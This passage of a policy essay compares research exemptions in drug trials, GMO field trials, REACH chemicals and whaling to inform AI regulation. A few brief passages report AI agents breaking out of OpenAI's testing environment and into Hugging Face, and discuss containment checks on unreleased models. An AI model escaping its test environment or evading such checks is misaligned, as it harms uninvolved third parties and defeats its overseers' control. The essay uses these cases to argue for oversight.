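Copyright still applies to works when they are passed on, so every new copy needs its own legal basis. Whether it also applies to a trained model depends on whether the model contains copies. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the Munich court found OpenAI's models had memorised lyrics and that this amounted to reproduction. The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in 2026, holding that offering the model in Germany was itself an infringement, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). On that view, a company that takes over a university's model may also become liable for the songs in it. The Freelance notes that a British court reached the opposite conclusion about memorisation in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability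 AI.

Data protection law still applies when a university passes personal data to a company. The company normally becomes a controller itself, and the university's research privileges do not pass to it with the data. The law is harder to apply to models. The EDPB wrote in December 2024 that a company using a model that someone else trained unlawfully should appropriately assess how it was developed. But if the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the training breached it.

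In a settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, to delete the Facebook data and any work derived from it. This removes the benefit of the transfer, but a regulator has to find the breach first, and the order binds only the people it names.

AI law usually applies afresh to the next user. Under the EU AI Act, for example, it applies afresh to the spin-off company that sells the hospital's triage model. New York's law on frontier models has a clause on developers who transfer a model to someone else. Quintais notes that the EU Act's copyright duties for general-purpose models do not apply directly to a university that only supplied a dataset.

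The conditions placed on the original researchers do not pass to the company. These include the ethics approval, the promise to use the data only for a study and, in practice, most research-only licences. The weakest protection is the opt-out from data mining. A photographer who opts out can enforce that refusal against a company that copies the picture, but not against the non-profit that found it, and perhaps not against a company that receives only the finished model.

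## How medical law separates clinical research from sale

In medicine, calling an activity research usually adds duties. An American doctor may prescribe an approved drug for a condition its label does not mention, to any number of patients, without seeking approval. If the doctor instead gives the drug to every second patient to find out whether it works, an ethics board normally has to review the plan and the patients have to consent.

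In the US, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, approves it. Before then, a clinical trial is the main lawful way to give people the drug. To get permission for a trial, the company must tell the FDA what it plans to do, whereas the AI Act's exemption for scientific research requires no notice.

### What counts as research on people

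The US federal rules on human subjects (45 CFR 46) define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that holds beyond the people studied. The University of Portland's *What is meant by research?* lists some activities the rules leave out, such as journalism, biography and oral history, which focus on particular people.

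The word "designed" makes the definition of research depend on purpose. A surgeon's review of last year's infections is not research if it is meant to improve one ward, but it probably is if it is meant to teach other hospitals.

Hospitals have argued about this border for years, because they call much of their work quality improvement. In the best-known case, more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan adopted five steps for inserting catheters, such as washing hands and disinfecting the skin, and bloodstream infections fell by up to 66% over 18 months. The ethics board at Johns Hopkins University, whose researchers led the project, had decided that it needed no review. In 2007 the federal Office for Human Research Protections disagreed, because the team was also studying whether the steps worked. The hospitals then stopped collecting data. After protests, the office accepted in 2008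 that hospitals could keep using the steps as ordinary care. The hospitals wanted their work not to count as research, while an AI company would want the opposite under Article 2(6).

The rules in 45 CFR 46 apply mainly to federally funded research. In 2012 Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between them, and published the results with academics at Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board did not review the experiment, because Facebook had run it for its own purposes.

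The FDA's rules apply no matter who pays. The FDA has its own definition of research, which according to Marshall University covers any experiment that involves a test article, such as a drug, and at least one human subject. *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), defines an experiment as any use of a drug except the use of a marketed drug in medical practice. This definition does not refer to knowledge or motive, so a clinic that injects patients with an unapproved drug cannot escape the rules by saying that it only wanted to treat them.

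### The investigational exemptions

A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an investigational new drug application, which the regulations treat as another name for a "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption". While the application is in effect, the company can ship the drug for trials without marketing approval. The application includes an overall research plan, a protocol for each study and the results of earlier tests, such as those on animals. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, and the agency can halt it later. An independent ethics board must also approve the study.

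The number of people exposed to the drug grows in steps. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and studies side effects and how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 involves no more than several hundred patients and tests whether the drug works. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand people and gathers the evidence for approval.

Makers of medical devices have a similar exemption. The FDA reviews studies of devices that pose a significant risk, and an ethics board alone can approve the others. In both fields, the rules stop the sponsor (whoever is responsible for the trial) from turning a study into a business. CustomsMobile and FindLaw both reproduce the version for devices, titled *Prohibition of promotion and other practices*.

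| | Drugs (21 CFR 312.7 and 312.8) | Devices (21 CFR 812.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | No promotion and no claims that the drug is safe or effective; scientific exchange is allowed | No promotion and no claims that the device is safe or effective |
| Sale | No commercial distribution or test marketing | No test marketing before approval |
| Charging | Only with the FDA's written permission, and only for direct costs | No more than the cost of manufacture, research, development and handling |
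| Ending the study | No undue prolonging once the results seem sufficient for a marketing application | No undue prolonging; prompt termination if the data show that approval cannot be justified |

The rule on ending drug studies requires a company with good results to stop testing and apply for approval, while the rule for devices requires a maker with bad results to end the study. Neither rule sets a number of months, so someone has to judge when the data are sufficient.

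The limits on charging are stricter for drugs. According to the eCFR, a sponsor that wants to charge for its own drug in a trial must show that the drug could offer a significant advantage over existing products, that the trial's data are essential for approval or a major change to the label, and that it could not run the trial without charging because the drug is extraordinarily expensive. It may then recover costs such as raw materials and shipping, but not its research spending, and an independent accountant must approve the calculation. These limits make the sponsor's motive much less important, because a company may hope to profit from selling the drug later but cannot profit from the trial.

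A study of a drug already on the market does not need an application to the FDA if it is not meant to support a new use or a significant change in the drug's label or advertising, does not significantly raise the risk to patients, and follows the rules on ethics review, consent and promotion. The ethics board may then be the only outside body that reviews the study.

The EU has a similar system for medicines. Under its Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since 2022, a sponsor applies through a single portal, and national authorities and ethics committees assess the trial. The sponsor must publish a summary of the results within a year of the trial's end. Participants do not pay for the medicine unless national law provides otherwise. EU law also bars a company from running an observational safety study of an approved medicine if running the study promotes the medicine's use.

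### Seeding trials

A seeding trial is a study that a drug company runs mainly to get doctors used to prescribing its product. Merck's marketing division devised one, called ADVANTAGE, in January 1999, before the company's painkiller Vioxx went on sale. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, 600 investigators randomly assigned 2,785 patients with osteoarthritis to Vioxx and 2,772 to an older painkiller, naproxen. The trial's stated aim was to compare the drugs' effects on the stomach and gut.

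Lawsuits over Vioxx exposed Merck's other aim by forcing the company to hand over internal documents. *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) analysed them. According to one set of slides, investigators should "gain experience with Vioxx prior to and during the critical launch phase". After the FDA approved the drug, Merck tracked how often the participating doctors prescribed it. *Bad seed?*, a news report on the analysis, quotes a marketing employee who granted that ADVANTAGE might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents". Merck did not tell the FDA, the ethics boards or the doctors about the marketing aims.

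Merck disputed this account. Its head of scientific affairs, Jonathan Edelman, said in a statement quoted by the trade magazine MM+M that the analysis relied on a limited selection of documents and that the study's objectives were scientific. Documents from a lawsuit are selective, and Hill and colleagues had disclosed a conflict of interest. But a senior research manager at Merck had called the study "intellectually redundant", according to *Bad seed?*. ABC7 New York reported that another Merck trial was already studying the same question.

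The second well-documented case is weaker as science. The drug company Parke-Davis ran STEPS, a study of its epilepsy drug Neurontin (gabapentin), after the FDA approved the drug in 1994. Psychiatric News' *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study* reports that STEPS had 772 investigators and 2,759 patients, fewer than four patients per investigator. There was no control group, and everybody knew which drug the patients were taking. Samuel Krumholz, David Egilman and Joseph Ross analysed the company's internal documents in 2011 and found that sales representatives recorded patients' data, sat in on appointments and promoted Neurontin there, according to MDedge's *Details of 'Unethical' Gabapentin Trial Revealed*.

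Parke-Davis's trial of Neurontin had no control group, but the company's marketing department used one to measure the trial's effect on prescriptions. It compared the investigators' prescriptions with those of neurologists outside the study and found an increase only among the investigators, whose Neurontin prescriptions rose by 38% after an introductory briefing.

One ethics board kept STEPS out of its medical centre. It rejected the study twice because the entry criteria and outcome measures were too vague to support any scientific conclusion. The company had not told ethics boards about its marketing plan, but this board could see from the protocol that the study was poor. ADVANTAGE would have been much harder to catch this way because it had random assignment and a comparison drug.

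The later penalties were for other marketing offences. Warner-Lambert, which owned Parke-Davis and by then belonged to Pfizer, pleaded guilty in 2004 to promoting Neurontin for unapproved uses. Merck agreed in 2011 to pay $950 million and plead guilty over promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use.

Seeding trials may well have continued. Barbour, Burch and colleagues (2016), in *Characterisation of trials where marketing purposes have been influential in study design*, examined 194 drug trials that six leading medical journals published in 2011, and suspected a marketing purpose in 41 (21%). The suspected trials recruited patients at a median of 171 centres, against 13 for the trials they considered genuine, and took 19 months to find their patients, against 32. Using many centres can have an innocent explanation, because it speeds up recruitment. The 21%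 figure also rests on the reviewers' judgement, without fixed criteria, and the journals' editors disagreed with it.

Barbour and colleagues also tried to distinguish suspected marketing trials from genuine research by their published features, but could not. The suspected trials were often better reported, for instance on side effects. An outsider who reads only what a company publishes is therefore unlikely to uncover a false research purpose.

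### Trials that patients pay to join

Some clinics sell unproven stem-cell treatments as trials and advertise them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government register that patients use to find studies. *Pay to participate stem cell clinical trials*, published by California's stem-cell research agency (CIRM), reports that the bioethicist Leigh Turner found 18 such studies by companies in 2017. Seven disclosed that patients paid, while the other 11 charged without mentioning it in the register. Officials did not vet the entries, but a listing made a clinic look respectable.

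A clinic in Panama, for example, gave 20 children with autism four infusions of stem cells each, with no control group, and reported possible benefits in a journal in 2019. Turner and Snyder pointed out in *Ethical issues concerning a pay-to-participate stem cell study* that parents had to pay $7,200 per child, which the clinic's article did not disclose. The clinic had been selling stem-cell treatments for over a decade. The payments may also have distorted the results, because the parents who paid also rated their children's symptoms.

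Some trials that charge participants are genuine research. King (2021) argues in *Paying to participate?* that good studies can also fail to win funding, so a lack of public money no longer proves that the science is bad. In 2019, an advisory committee to the US health department accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to charge, and drew up questions for ethics boards, such as why the researchers cannot use ordinary funding. By 2021 the department had not turned this advice into official guidance.

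US regulators have mostly acted against the sale of stem cell treatments, rather than against clinics' claims to be doing research. The FDA raided clinics in 2017, according to *NIH Considers Action on Pay-to-Participate Trials* (2017). The agency held back from enforcing some of its rules until May 2021, according to *Confronting medical grifting*. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for the FDA against Californian clinics that injected patients with cells from their own fat. A package of 12 treatments could cost $41,500, according to KQED's *How a Court Ruling Affects California Stem Cell Clinics*.

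The number of American clinics offering unproven stem-cell treatments has nevertheless risen 4.5-fold since 2016, according to *An analysis of stem cell training programs for physicians in the US*. Some states have passed laws that make federal enforcement harder. In August 2026 the FDA was still sending warning letters about unapproved products, including *R3 Medical Companies* (2026), which concerns products made from umbilical cords. Enforcement seems to have worked better in Australia and Canada. *Unproven stem cell-based interventions marketed as treatments in Panama* reports that regulators' action there brought a notable decrease in the business, though sales continue in Panama.

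Stricter rules on sale can also lead clinics to present treatment as research. *Clinical use of autologous cell-based therapies in an evolving regulatory landscape* reports a patient survey in which 41 people, or 91% of those who had received their cells in a clinical trial, had paid to take part. The paper presumes that many of the doctors ran trials mainly to comply with regulation.

### Tests labelled "research use only"

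A research exemption lets makers of diagnostic tests sell a product without FDA review while it is still in the laboratory phase of development, if it is labeled "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures."

Many buyers are hospital laboratories, which can build their own tests from research products. For decades the FDA mostly did not regulate these tests. A manufacturer could therefore sell a research product to a laboratory that used it on patients, and each could say the other was responsible for the result.

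In June 2010 the FDA wrote to Illumina, a maker of equipment for reading DNA. Illumina had labelled a product for research only, but the agency said the company was knowingly supplying it to 23andMe and deCODE Genetics, which sold genetic tests to the public. This was easy to discover because both customers advertised openly. 23andMe stopped selling health reports after an FDA warning in 2013 and began selling authorised ones in 2015.

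Sales of research products to hospital laboratories are less visible. In 2011 the FDA proposed that manufacturers stop selling these products to laboratories they knew were using them to diagnose patients. Manufacturers and laboratories objected that patients depended on these tests, some of which had no approved alternative. In its final guidance of 2013, the FDA dropped the proposal and told manufacturers it would consider all the circumstances of a sale, such as advertising and technical support. In 2024 the agency issued a rule to regulate the laboratories' own tests as devices, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. Manufacturers still sell research products to laboratories that use them for diagnosis, but only part of this is abuse, since many of the tests are useful.

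A "research use only" label gives little protection when the seller's conduct contradicts it. In December 2024 the FDA warned online sellers of weight-loss drugs with this label because their websites showed that they expected customers to inject the drugs. The agency can consider how a company sells a product as well as how the company describes it. Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's own documents, so a careful provider has more control over the evidence.

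### What AI law could borrow

Prior notice would be the easiest feature to copy. An AI company that wanted to use an unreleased model under a research exemption could confidentially tell an authority what the model is, who will use it and for what. Its competitors would learn nothing, and the authority would have a record to check later use against.

A written protocol would let reviewers judge the research itself, as the ethics board did when it rejected STEPS, without having to guess the company's motive. It would have to name the question, the methods and the results that would end the study. Independent review is harder to arrange because few people outside the large AI companies know enough about their models, and many of those who do have worked for one. Even with a protocol, reviewers can miss a study's purpose if the company withholds it, as happened when ethics boards reviewed the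 ADVANTAGE seeding trial.

Limits on charging would suit pilots such as those a hiring-software vendor might run. A vendor that could recover only a pilot's direct costs would have much less reason to extend it. An end date would also help, and the AI Act already sets one for real-world tests of high-risk systems.

These rules work in medicine because the law forbids the sale of unapproved drugs. A sponsor accepts the conditions of a trial to be exempt from that ban, and finishes the trial because it cannot sell the drug until it does. The EU has no comparable ban on general-purpose AI models, so a company may release one without approval if it meets its duties. A legislator who wanted companies to apply for a research permit would first have to forbid something they can now do without one.

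Drug trials also have an endpoint, a result that the sponsor and the FDA can agree on in advance, such as fewer heart attacks after two years. Researchers could agree on a similar endpoint for a model that ranks emergency patients, but not for a general-purpose model, because it has thousands of uses and developers do not agree on what evidence would show that it is safe. Without an endpoint, nobody can tell when a company is needlessly prolonging its research. Developers also keep changing their models, while a trial normally tests the same drug from beginning to end.

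A clinical trial has known subjects who agree to the risk and can leave. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, the people at risk had not joined any study, and no consent form could have covered them. Rules for research on dangerous viruses, which require secure laboratories to protect people outside, may be a better model for this kind of risk.

The limits on charging would also not cover the main commercial benefit of an unreleased frontier model. A drug company gains little from an experimental drug until the drug can be sold, but an AI company can benefit from a model like Anthropic's Model 2 without charging anybody. A rule to prevent this would have to limit what the company does with the model during the research, and the American rules on drugs and devices contain no such limit.

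## How field trials of modified crops and research chemicals are regulated

EU law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) bases duties on where the work takes place. University and seed company laboratories alike have some duties while they keep an organism contained, and more once they plant it in a field. Like the AI Act, the law ties duties to the stage of the work, but it does not exempt the research stage.

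### Three stages for modified organisms

The European Union's Directive 2009/41/EC governs contained use, in which barriers such as sealed rooms and filters keep modified micro-organisms in. Many member states apply similar rules to modified plants and animals. *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) applies outside the laboratory. Part B covers releases for any purpose other than marketing, and Part C covers marketing.

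| | Contained use | Research release (Part B) | Marketing (Part C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Risk assessment that puts the work in one of four classes | Technical dossier and environmental risk assessment | Dossier, risk assessment and results of earlier releases |
| Permission | Notice for the first use of a site; consent for the two riskiest classes | Written consent for the release | Written consent, after other member states can object |
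| Monitoring | Checks on the barriers; accident reports | Monitoring plan; report on the results | Monitoring plan, labelling and tracing through the supply chain |

An applicant for a field trial tells the national authority about the organism, the site, the staff, and its plans for monitoring, waste and emergencies. The authority has 90 days to reply, not counting time spent waiting for further information, and a public consultation can extend this by up to 30 days. The applicant may start only with written consent. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a real-world test can count as approved if the authority doesn't reply.

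If the authority later learns of new risks, it can change the trial's conditions, suspend the trial or end it. After the trial, the applicant has to report any risks to health or the environment that it revealed, with particular attention to products the applicant intends to sell.

Nobody may sell material from trial plants without marketing consent. Supplying seed to a partner for an approved trial does not count as marketing, so a company can work with universities and farmers, who may use the seed only for the trial.

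A company that applies to market a crop must submit the results of its earlier releases, including those outside the EU. Consent lasts at most ten years, and the company can apply to renew it. A pending proposal would remove the time limit for modified micro-organisms, according to Applied Microbiology International, a scientific society. Food and feed have a separate, central procedure.

### Why a research release needs a permit

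Recital 4 of the directive states that living organisms may reproduce and cross borders whether they are released in large or small amounts, for experiments or as products, and that the effects may be irreversible. Pollen from a university's plot can fertilise a neighbour's crop as easily as pollen from a company's.

The legislators therefore adopted the "step by step" principle, under which a developer may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only gradually, and only if the earlier steps show that the next one is safe. They also wrote that no GMO should be considered for marketing without satisfactory field testing in the ecosystems it could affect. A company has to go through the research stage to reach the market, as in drug development.

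EU countries received about a hundred notifications of field trials with modified plants in 2009, but only around ten a year by the mid-2010s, partly because of the permit requirements and partly because European shops and consumers were avoiding modified food. The directive also requires authorities to inform the public about every trial, which helps neighbouring farmers but makes trials easier for vandals to find. In August 2010 activists tore up a trial of modified grapevines at a public research institute in Colmar, France.

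### Field trials in the United States

The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, regulates most American field trials. For familiar crops, a developer has usually needed only to notify the agency, which normally responds within 30 days. The developer does not have to submit detailed methods, but it must meet performance standards, such as keeping trial seed separate and making sure no plants persist after the trial. Riskier trials, such as trials of crops that produce medicines, need a permit with specific conditions. APHIS replaced notifications with permits in 2020, but a federal court in California struck down that reform in December 2024 and the agency returned to its older rules.

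Before selling a crop, a developer normally asks APHIS to declare that the crop no longer needs regulation. If the agency agrees, its control over the crop ends. The decision has no expiry date, and no routine monitoring follows.

Notifying a regulator of a trial is useful only if someone follows up. In December 2005 the department's inspector general reported that APHIS lacked basic information about the trials it had approved, including where and how developers were growing the crops and what happened to them afterwards. Within eight months, a crop from an old trial had turned up in the food supply.

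### Rice in 2006 and wheat in 2013

LLRICE601 was a long-grain rice that could survive the weedkiller glufosinate. Aventis CropScience, which Bayer bought in 2002, tested it in fields between 1998 and 2001 and never tried to sell it. On 18 August 2006 the US agriculture secretary, Mike Johanns, announced that traces of it were in commercial rice. Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, and the EU demanded tests on shipments. A study for Greenpeace put the worldwide cost at between $741 million and $1.285 billion. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle the claims of about 11,000 American farmers.

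APHIS investigated for more than a year. It traced the modified rice to a conventional variety, Cheniere, but could not establish whether pollen had carried the gene there or somebody had mixed up the seed. It took no enforcement action. It lacked some of the records and seed samples it needed, and later proposed that developers keep both.

In November 2006, APHIS approved LLRICE601 for unrestricted use because it resembled two types of rice that the agency had already cleared. The Food and Drug Administration had found no safety concern. Critics objected that a crop's escape should not help its developer get approval. The objection is fair in principle, but Bayer gained nothing from the approval, since it had no plans to sell the rice and the settlement cost it far more than any likely fine.

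In 2013 a farmer in eastern Oregon sprayed a fallow field with the weedkiller glyphosate and noticed that some wheat plants survived. Researchers at Oregon State University tested the plants, and on 29 May APHIS announced that the plants carried a gene from a Monsanto wheat. Monsanto had tested that wheat in 16 states between 1998 and 2005 but dropped its plans to sell it. Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases of American wheat for about two months.

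APHIS found no modified wheat in commercial supplies and closed the Oregon case in September 2014, calling it an isolated occurrence. It could not determine how the wheat had reached the field. A Monsanto executive had suggested sabotage, but APHIS did not confirm this. Monsanto later settled with wheat growers for about $2.4 million. When APHIS closed the case, it also disclosed that modified wheat was growing at a research station in Montana where trials had ended in 2003.

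In both cases the developer had permission for its trials, and the escape came to light years after the trials ended. Both crops carried a known piece of DNA that laboratories could test for. Without it, the Oregon farmer would have seen only an unusually hardy weed. In 2002, inspectors caught a similar problem within the same year by visiting the site, a Nebraska soybean field where they found sprouting corn that the company ProdiGene had modified to produce a pig vaccine. The department had about 500,000 bushels of soybeans destroyed, and ProdiGene agreed to pay a $250,000 fine and the cost of the clean-up.

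### A definition that favours older methods

Since the first half of the twentieth century, plant breeders have used radiation and chemicals to alter the DNA of seeds at random, keeping the few plants that have a useful new trait. This method, called mutation breeding or mutagenesis, produced Golden Promise, a barley long popular with whisky distillers. The EU directive defines plants bred this way as genetically modified but exempts them from its duties, because breeders had long used the technique with a good safety record.

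Yew and colleagues use this as an example of firms moving outside the scope of a law, writing that when the EU began to regulate GMOs, seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals to make unregulated crops with similar qualities. Breeders had released many such varieties long before the EU had any GMO law, but the exemption did make the method more valuable. The chemical company BASF's Clearfield range includes oilseed rape made tolerant of a weedkiller by mutagenesis. A seed company can sell it in Europe without GMO consent or a GMO label, but would need both for a plant that got the same kind of tolerance from an inserted gene.

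Gene editing made the definition harder to apply. Tools such as CRISPR can change DNA at a chosen place without leaving foreign genes in the plant, so breeders could argue that editing counts as mutagenesis. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups challenged France's rules, and on 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record. Plants made with techniques that appeared or mostly developed after 2001 need consent. The court reasoned that the new techniques might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes and could produce new varieties much faster. In 2023 it accepted that random mutagenesis on cells in a laboratory dish could still be exempt.

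Breeders now needed a permit to field-test a plant with one deliberate change made by CRISPR, but not one with thousands of random changes made by gamma rays. Many plant scientists called this absurd. The court's reading did follow the legislators' stated reason for the exemption, a record of safe use, which a new technique cannot have however precise it is. In a survey by the seed industry association Euroseeds, about 40% of small and medium-sized companies and a third of large ones said they had stopped or reduced their work on the new techniques because of the ruling. Companies that oppose a rule have a reason to overstate its effects, but it is plausible that the ruling reduced this work.

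American law has also influenced how companies modify plants. APHIS's older rules cover a modified plant mainly if the developer used a plant pest, such as the bacterium that many laboratories use to insert genes. The lawn company Scotts made a grass resistant to weedkiller by shooting genes into its cells on tiny metal particles, using no plant pest DNA. In 2011 APHIS confirmed that its rules did not cover the grass, although the grass had the same kind of trait as crops that the agency did regulate.

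### The EU's new rules for gene-edited plants

The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) classifies plants by their characteristics instead of the technique used to make them. It covers plants that breeders have changed at targeted places in their DNA, or given genes from plants with which they could be crossed. Category 1 contains plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and whose genetic changes stay within limits on size and number. Category 2 contains all the others, along with any plants that breeders design to survive weedkillers or produce a known insecticide.

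A breeder needs a declaration of category 1 status before the first field trial in the EU. The national authority has 30 working days to check the plant, and the Commission and other member states then have 20 days to object. The check involves no risk assessment. If the plant passes, the GMO rules do not apply to it, and the same declaration is valid for marketing. The legislators reasoned that the criteria concern the plant's DNA, whatever the breeder plans to do with it. For these plants, the rules therefore no longer distinguish between research and commercial planting. Category 2 plants still need consent for each stage.

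The legislators also had a practical reason for the change. They acknowledged that laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from a conventionally bred one with the same DNA sequence. To enforce the old rule, an authority would have had to rely on the breeder's account of how it made the plant, much as an authority applying the AI Act's purpose test has to rely on the company's account of its aims.

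According to the European Commission, the EU's new regulation on gene-edited plants entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the plants remain under the existing GMO rules until then. The campaign group GMWatch reported in *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* that a coalition of plant breeders, farmers and food businesses had challenged the regulation in the EU's courts.

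### England's rules for precision-bred plants

England acted earlier. The High Court's *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State* (2026) describes a research exemption created by regulations in 2022, which lifted some GMO requirements for plants that could have come from traditional breeding, as long as nobody marketed them. A 2023 law then created a separate regime for "precision bred" organisms that also covers marketing. To run a field trial, a developer sends the government a release notice and follows it. To market the plant, the developer needs confirmation that it is precision bred, which the government can give only after a report from its scientific advisers. A public register lists release and marketing notices.

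The main dispute is about the effect on people outside the trial. Joseph Wookey, an organic farmer in Wiltshire, told the court that the old rules required a public notice, which let nearby farms prepare for a release, and that the new regime has no equivalent. An organic farm can lose its certification if modified plants get into its supply chain. The government replied that farmers can protect their fields with existing practices, such as buffer strips. But a farmer has to know about a trial to plant a buffer strip against it, and a register entry is a weaker warning than advance notice.

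The detailed regulations took effect on 13 November 2025, according to the law firm Leigh Day, which represents the campaigners. The court ruled for the campaigners on 4 June 2026 but left the remedy open, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* update explains. In October, Case (2026), in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*, reported that a hearing on the remedy would follow in November. The ministry has meanwhile kept its policy of not requiring labels, according to GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid*. Under a new food trade agreement with the EU, England can keep its regime until 2028, but what happens after that is uncertain, writes Morrison (2026), in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*

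### Research chemicals under REACH

REACH exempts scientific research only if it takes place under controlled conditions and stays below one tonne of a substance a year, the definition that Pistillo borrows to interpret the AI Act. Companies have to register a substance, with safety data, only if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year, so a laboratory below that limit has nothing to register, whatever its purpose. The exemption matters mainly for the most dangerous substances, because it lets researchers use small amounts without the special authorisation or set restrictions that would otherwise apply. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) accepts that even routine quality control in a company's laboratory can qualify. This would look like a loophole if the exemption depended on the purpose of the work, but it does little harm here because the quantity is small and the conditions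 are controlled.

Product development often needs more than a tonne of a substance, for instance to try out a new production process in a pilot plant. A separate REACH exemption frees the company from registration for five years, provided the quantity does not exceed what the research needs. The company has to notify ECHA of the substance, the estimated quantity, and the customers taking part in the research, and can normally start two weeks later.

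ECHA can require that only staff of the listed customers handle the substance, under reasonably controlled conditions, that the general public never receives it, and that the company collects what is left over when the exemption ends. It can also extend the exemption by up to five years, or by up to ten if the company uses the substance only to develop medicines or does not market it.

A company that develops a product therefore does not need to call its work science. It can use a separate route, but it must disclose its work to the authority and keep the substance away from the public. Companies file at most a few hundred notifications a year, while REACH has more than 20,000 registered substances. That suggests that few companies use research to postpone registration, although any that ignored the conditions might not appear in these figures.

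The weakness of this exemption is that it can last fifteen years, long enough for a substance to become part of a firm's normal production. ECHA has to judge from the firm's own research programme whether an extension is justified.

### Which safeguards could be measured for AI

Notification would be the easiest safeguard to adopt, because an authority can check whether and when a company sent a notice. The notice could follow REACH and name the model, its expected scale of use and everyone with access to it. Choosing the event that triggers the notice is harder. A seed company knows when it plants a field, but an AI company may start using a model gradually, while still training it. The trigger could be the start of a training run above a set size or the first use of the model by staff outside its development team, since the company's own logs would record both.

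A quantity cap is also possible, but training computation, which the AI Act already counts, is a poor equivalent of tonnes of a chemical. It measures how much work went into a model, not how widely it is used, and a company can run one copy of a trained model or many thousands. A closer equivalent would be a limit on the computation a company uses to run an exempt model, or on the number of staff who use it. Such a limit would let researchers study a model like Anthropic's Model 2 without letting the whole company use it to write software.

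Any cap would influence what companies build, as the definition of mutagenesis did. If the cap counted only training computation, a developer could train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and keep much of the larger model's ability while staying under the cap. If it counted only use, the developer could move the work to a partner company, so the cap would have to cover everyone with access to the model. A cap high enough to count a frontier training run as small-scale research would not be useful. Such a run would need a separate, time-limited exemption that requires notification, like the one for product development under REACH.

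An inspector can check whether a model has an internet connection, which accounts it can use, who can copy its weights and whether the company records its actions. These checks resemble those on a sealed laboratory, but the four classes of contained use depend on knowing roughly what an organism can do. Unlike the agents that broke out of OpenAI's testing environment, a microbe also does not search for a way out. An inspection can therefore confirm that barriers exist, but not that they will hold against a more capable model.

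The "step by step" principle would be even harder to apply to AI, because it depends on earlier steps predicting the next one. A plant that behaves well on one hectare will probably behave similarly on ten, although rare events such as cross-pollination become more likely. But a larger training run can give a model abilities that smaller versions lacked, and developers discover many of them only by testing the finished model. An authority could still require tests before each increase in access, from a few researchers to the whole staff and then to customers.

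The EU's new rule for edited plants also suggests exempting AI models that are no more capable than those already on the market. This would be harder to apply to AI, because an authority can count the changes in a plant's DNA but can only estimate a model's abilities from tests, and a company that wanted the exemption would have a reason to run those tests badly.

AI has no equivalent of the DNA test that detected the rice and the wheat. A developer could compare leaked model weights with the original. But code that an unreleased model wrote for a commercial product usually carries no mark of its origin, so an authority would need the company's records to trace it.

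## Disputes over claimed scientific purpose in whaling, fishing and patents

Regulators cannot measure purpose the way they can weigh a chemical or test seed for a stray gene. When people relying on a research exemption claim that their work is research, a court or another outside body has to decide whether to believe them. Judges have done this in disputes over whaling and patents, and the EU faced a similar claim about fishing with electric current.

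### The permit to kill whales for research

Governments signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946 to conserve whale stocks so that whaling could continue. Under Article VIII, a government may permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever number and on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. The Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), where the member governments meet, comments on proposed permits but cannot refuse them.

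Article VIII also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, and lets the government decide what happens to the proceeds. Selling the meat is therefore lawful, but it means a larger study earns more money.

Scientific permits mattered much less while commercial whaling was legal. In 1982 the IWC adopted a moratorium that set commercial catch limits at zero. Japan objected, which exempted it from the ban, but withdrew its objection in 1986. In the first season after the moratorium took effect for Japan, it began an Antarctic research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. The successor, JARPA II, started in November 2005, before the Scientific Committee had finished reviewing JARPA. Its yearly targets were 850 minke whales (plus or minus 10%), 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales. The Japanese government gave the permits to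 the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation it subsidised.

Australia sued Japan over its Antarctic whaling in 2010. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014) records Australia's evidence about motive, including a Japanese official's statement in 1983 that the government wanted "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such statements out of context. It said it had started the research because the IWC had cited a lack of data to justify the moratorium. A government could easily have wanted both to continue whaling and to collect the missing data.

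### Reasonable for the stated objectives

The Court decided the case without choosing between these accounts. It split the treaty's phrase into two parts and first asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research.

Australia proposed four criteria for scientific research: defined and achievable objectives, appropriate methods, peer review and no harm to whale stocks. The Court said these criteria described well-conceived research, which is not necessarily what the treaty means by scientific research, and declined to offer its own definition. It accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as research because scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data.

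The second part of the test was whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. The Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It expected Japan to explain the objective basis for the permits it had issued, but did not judge whether the aims were important or the methods were the best available.

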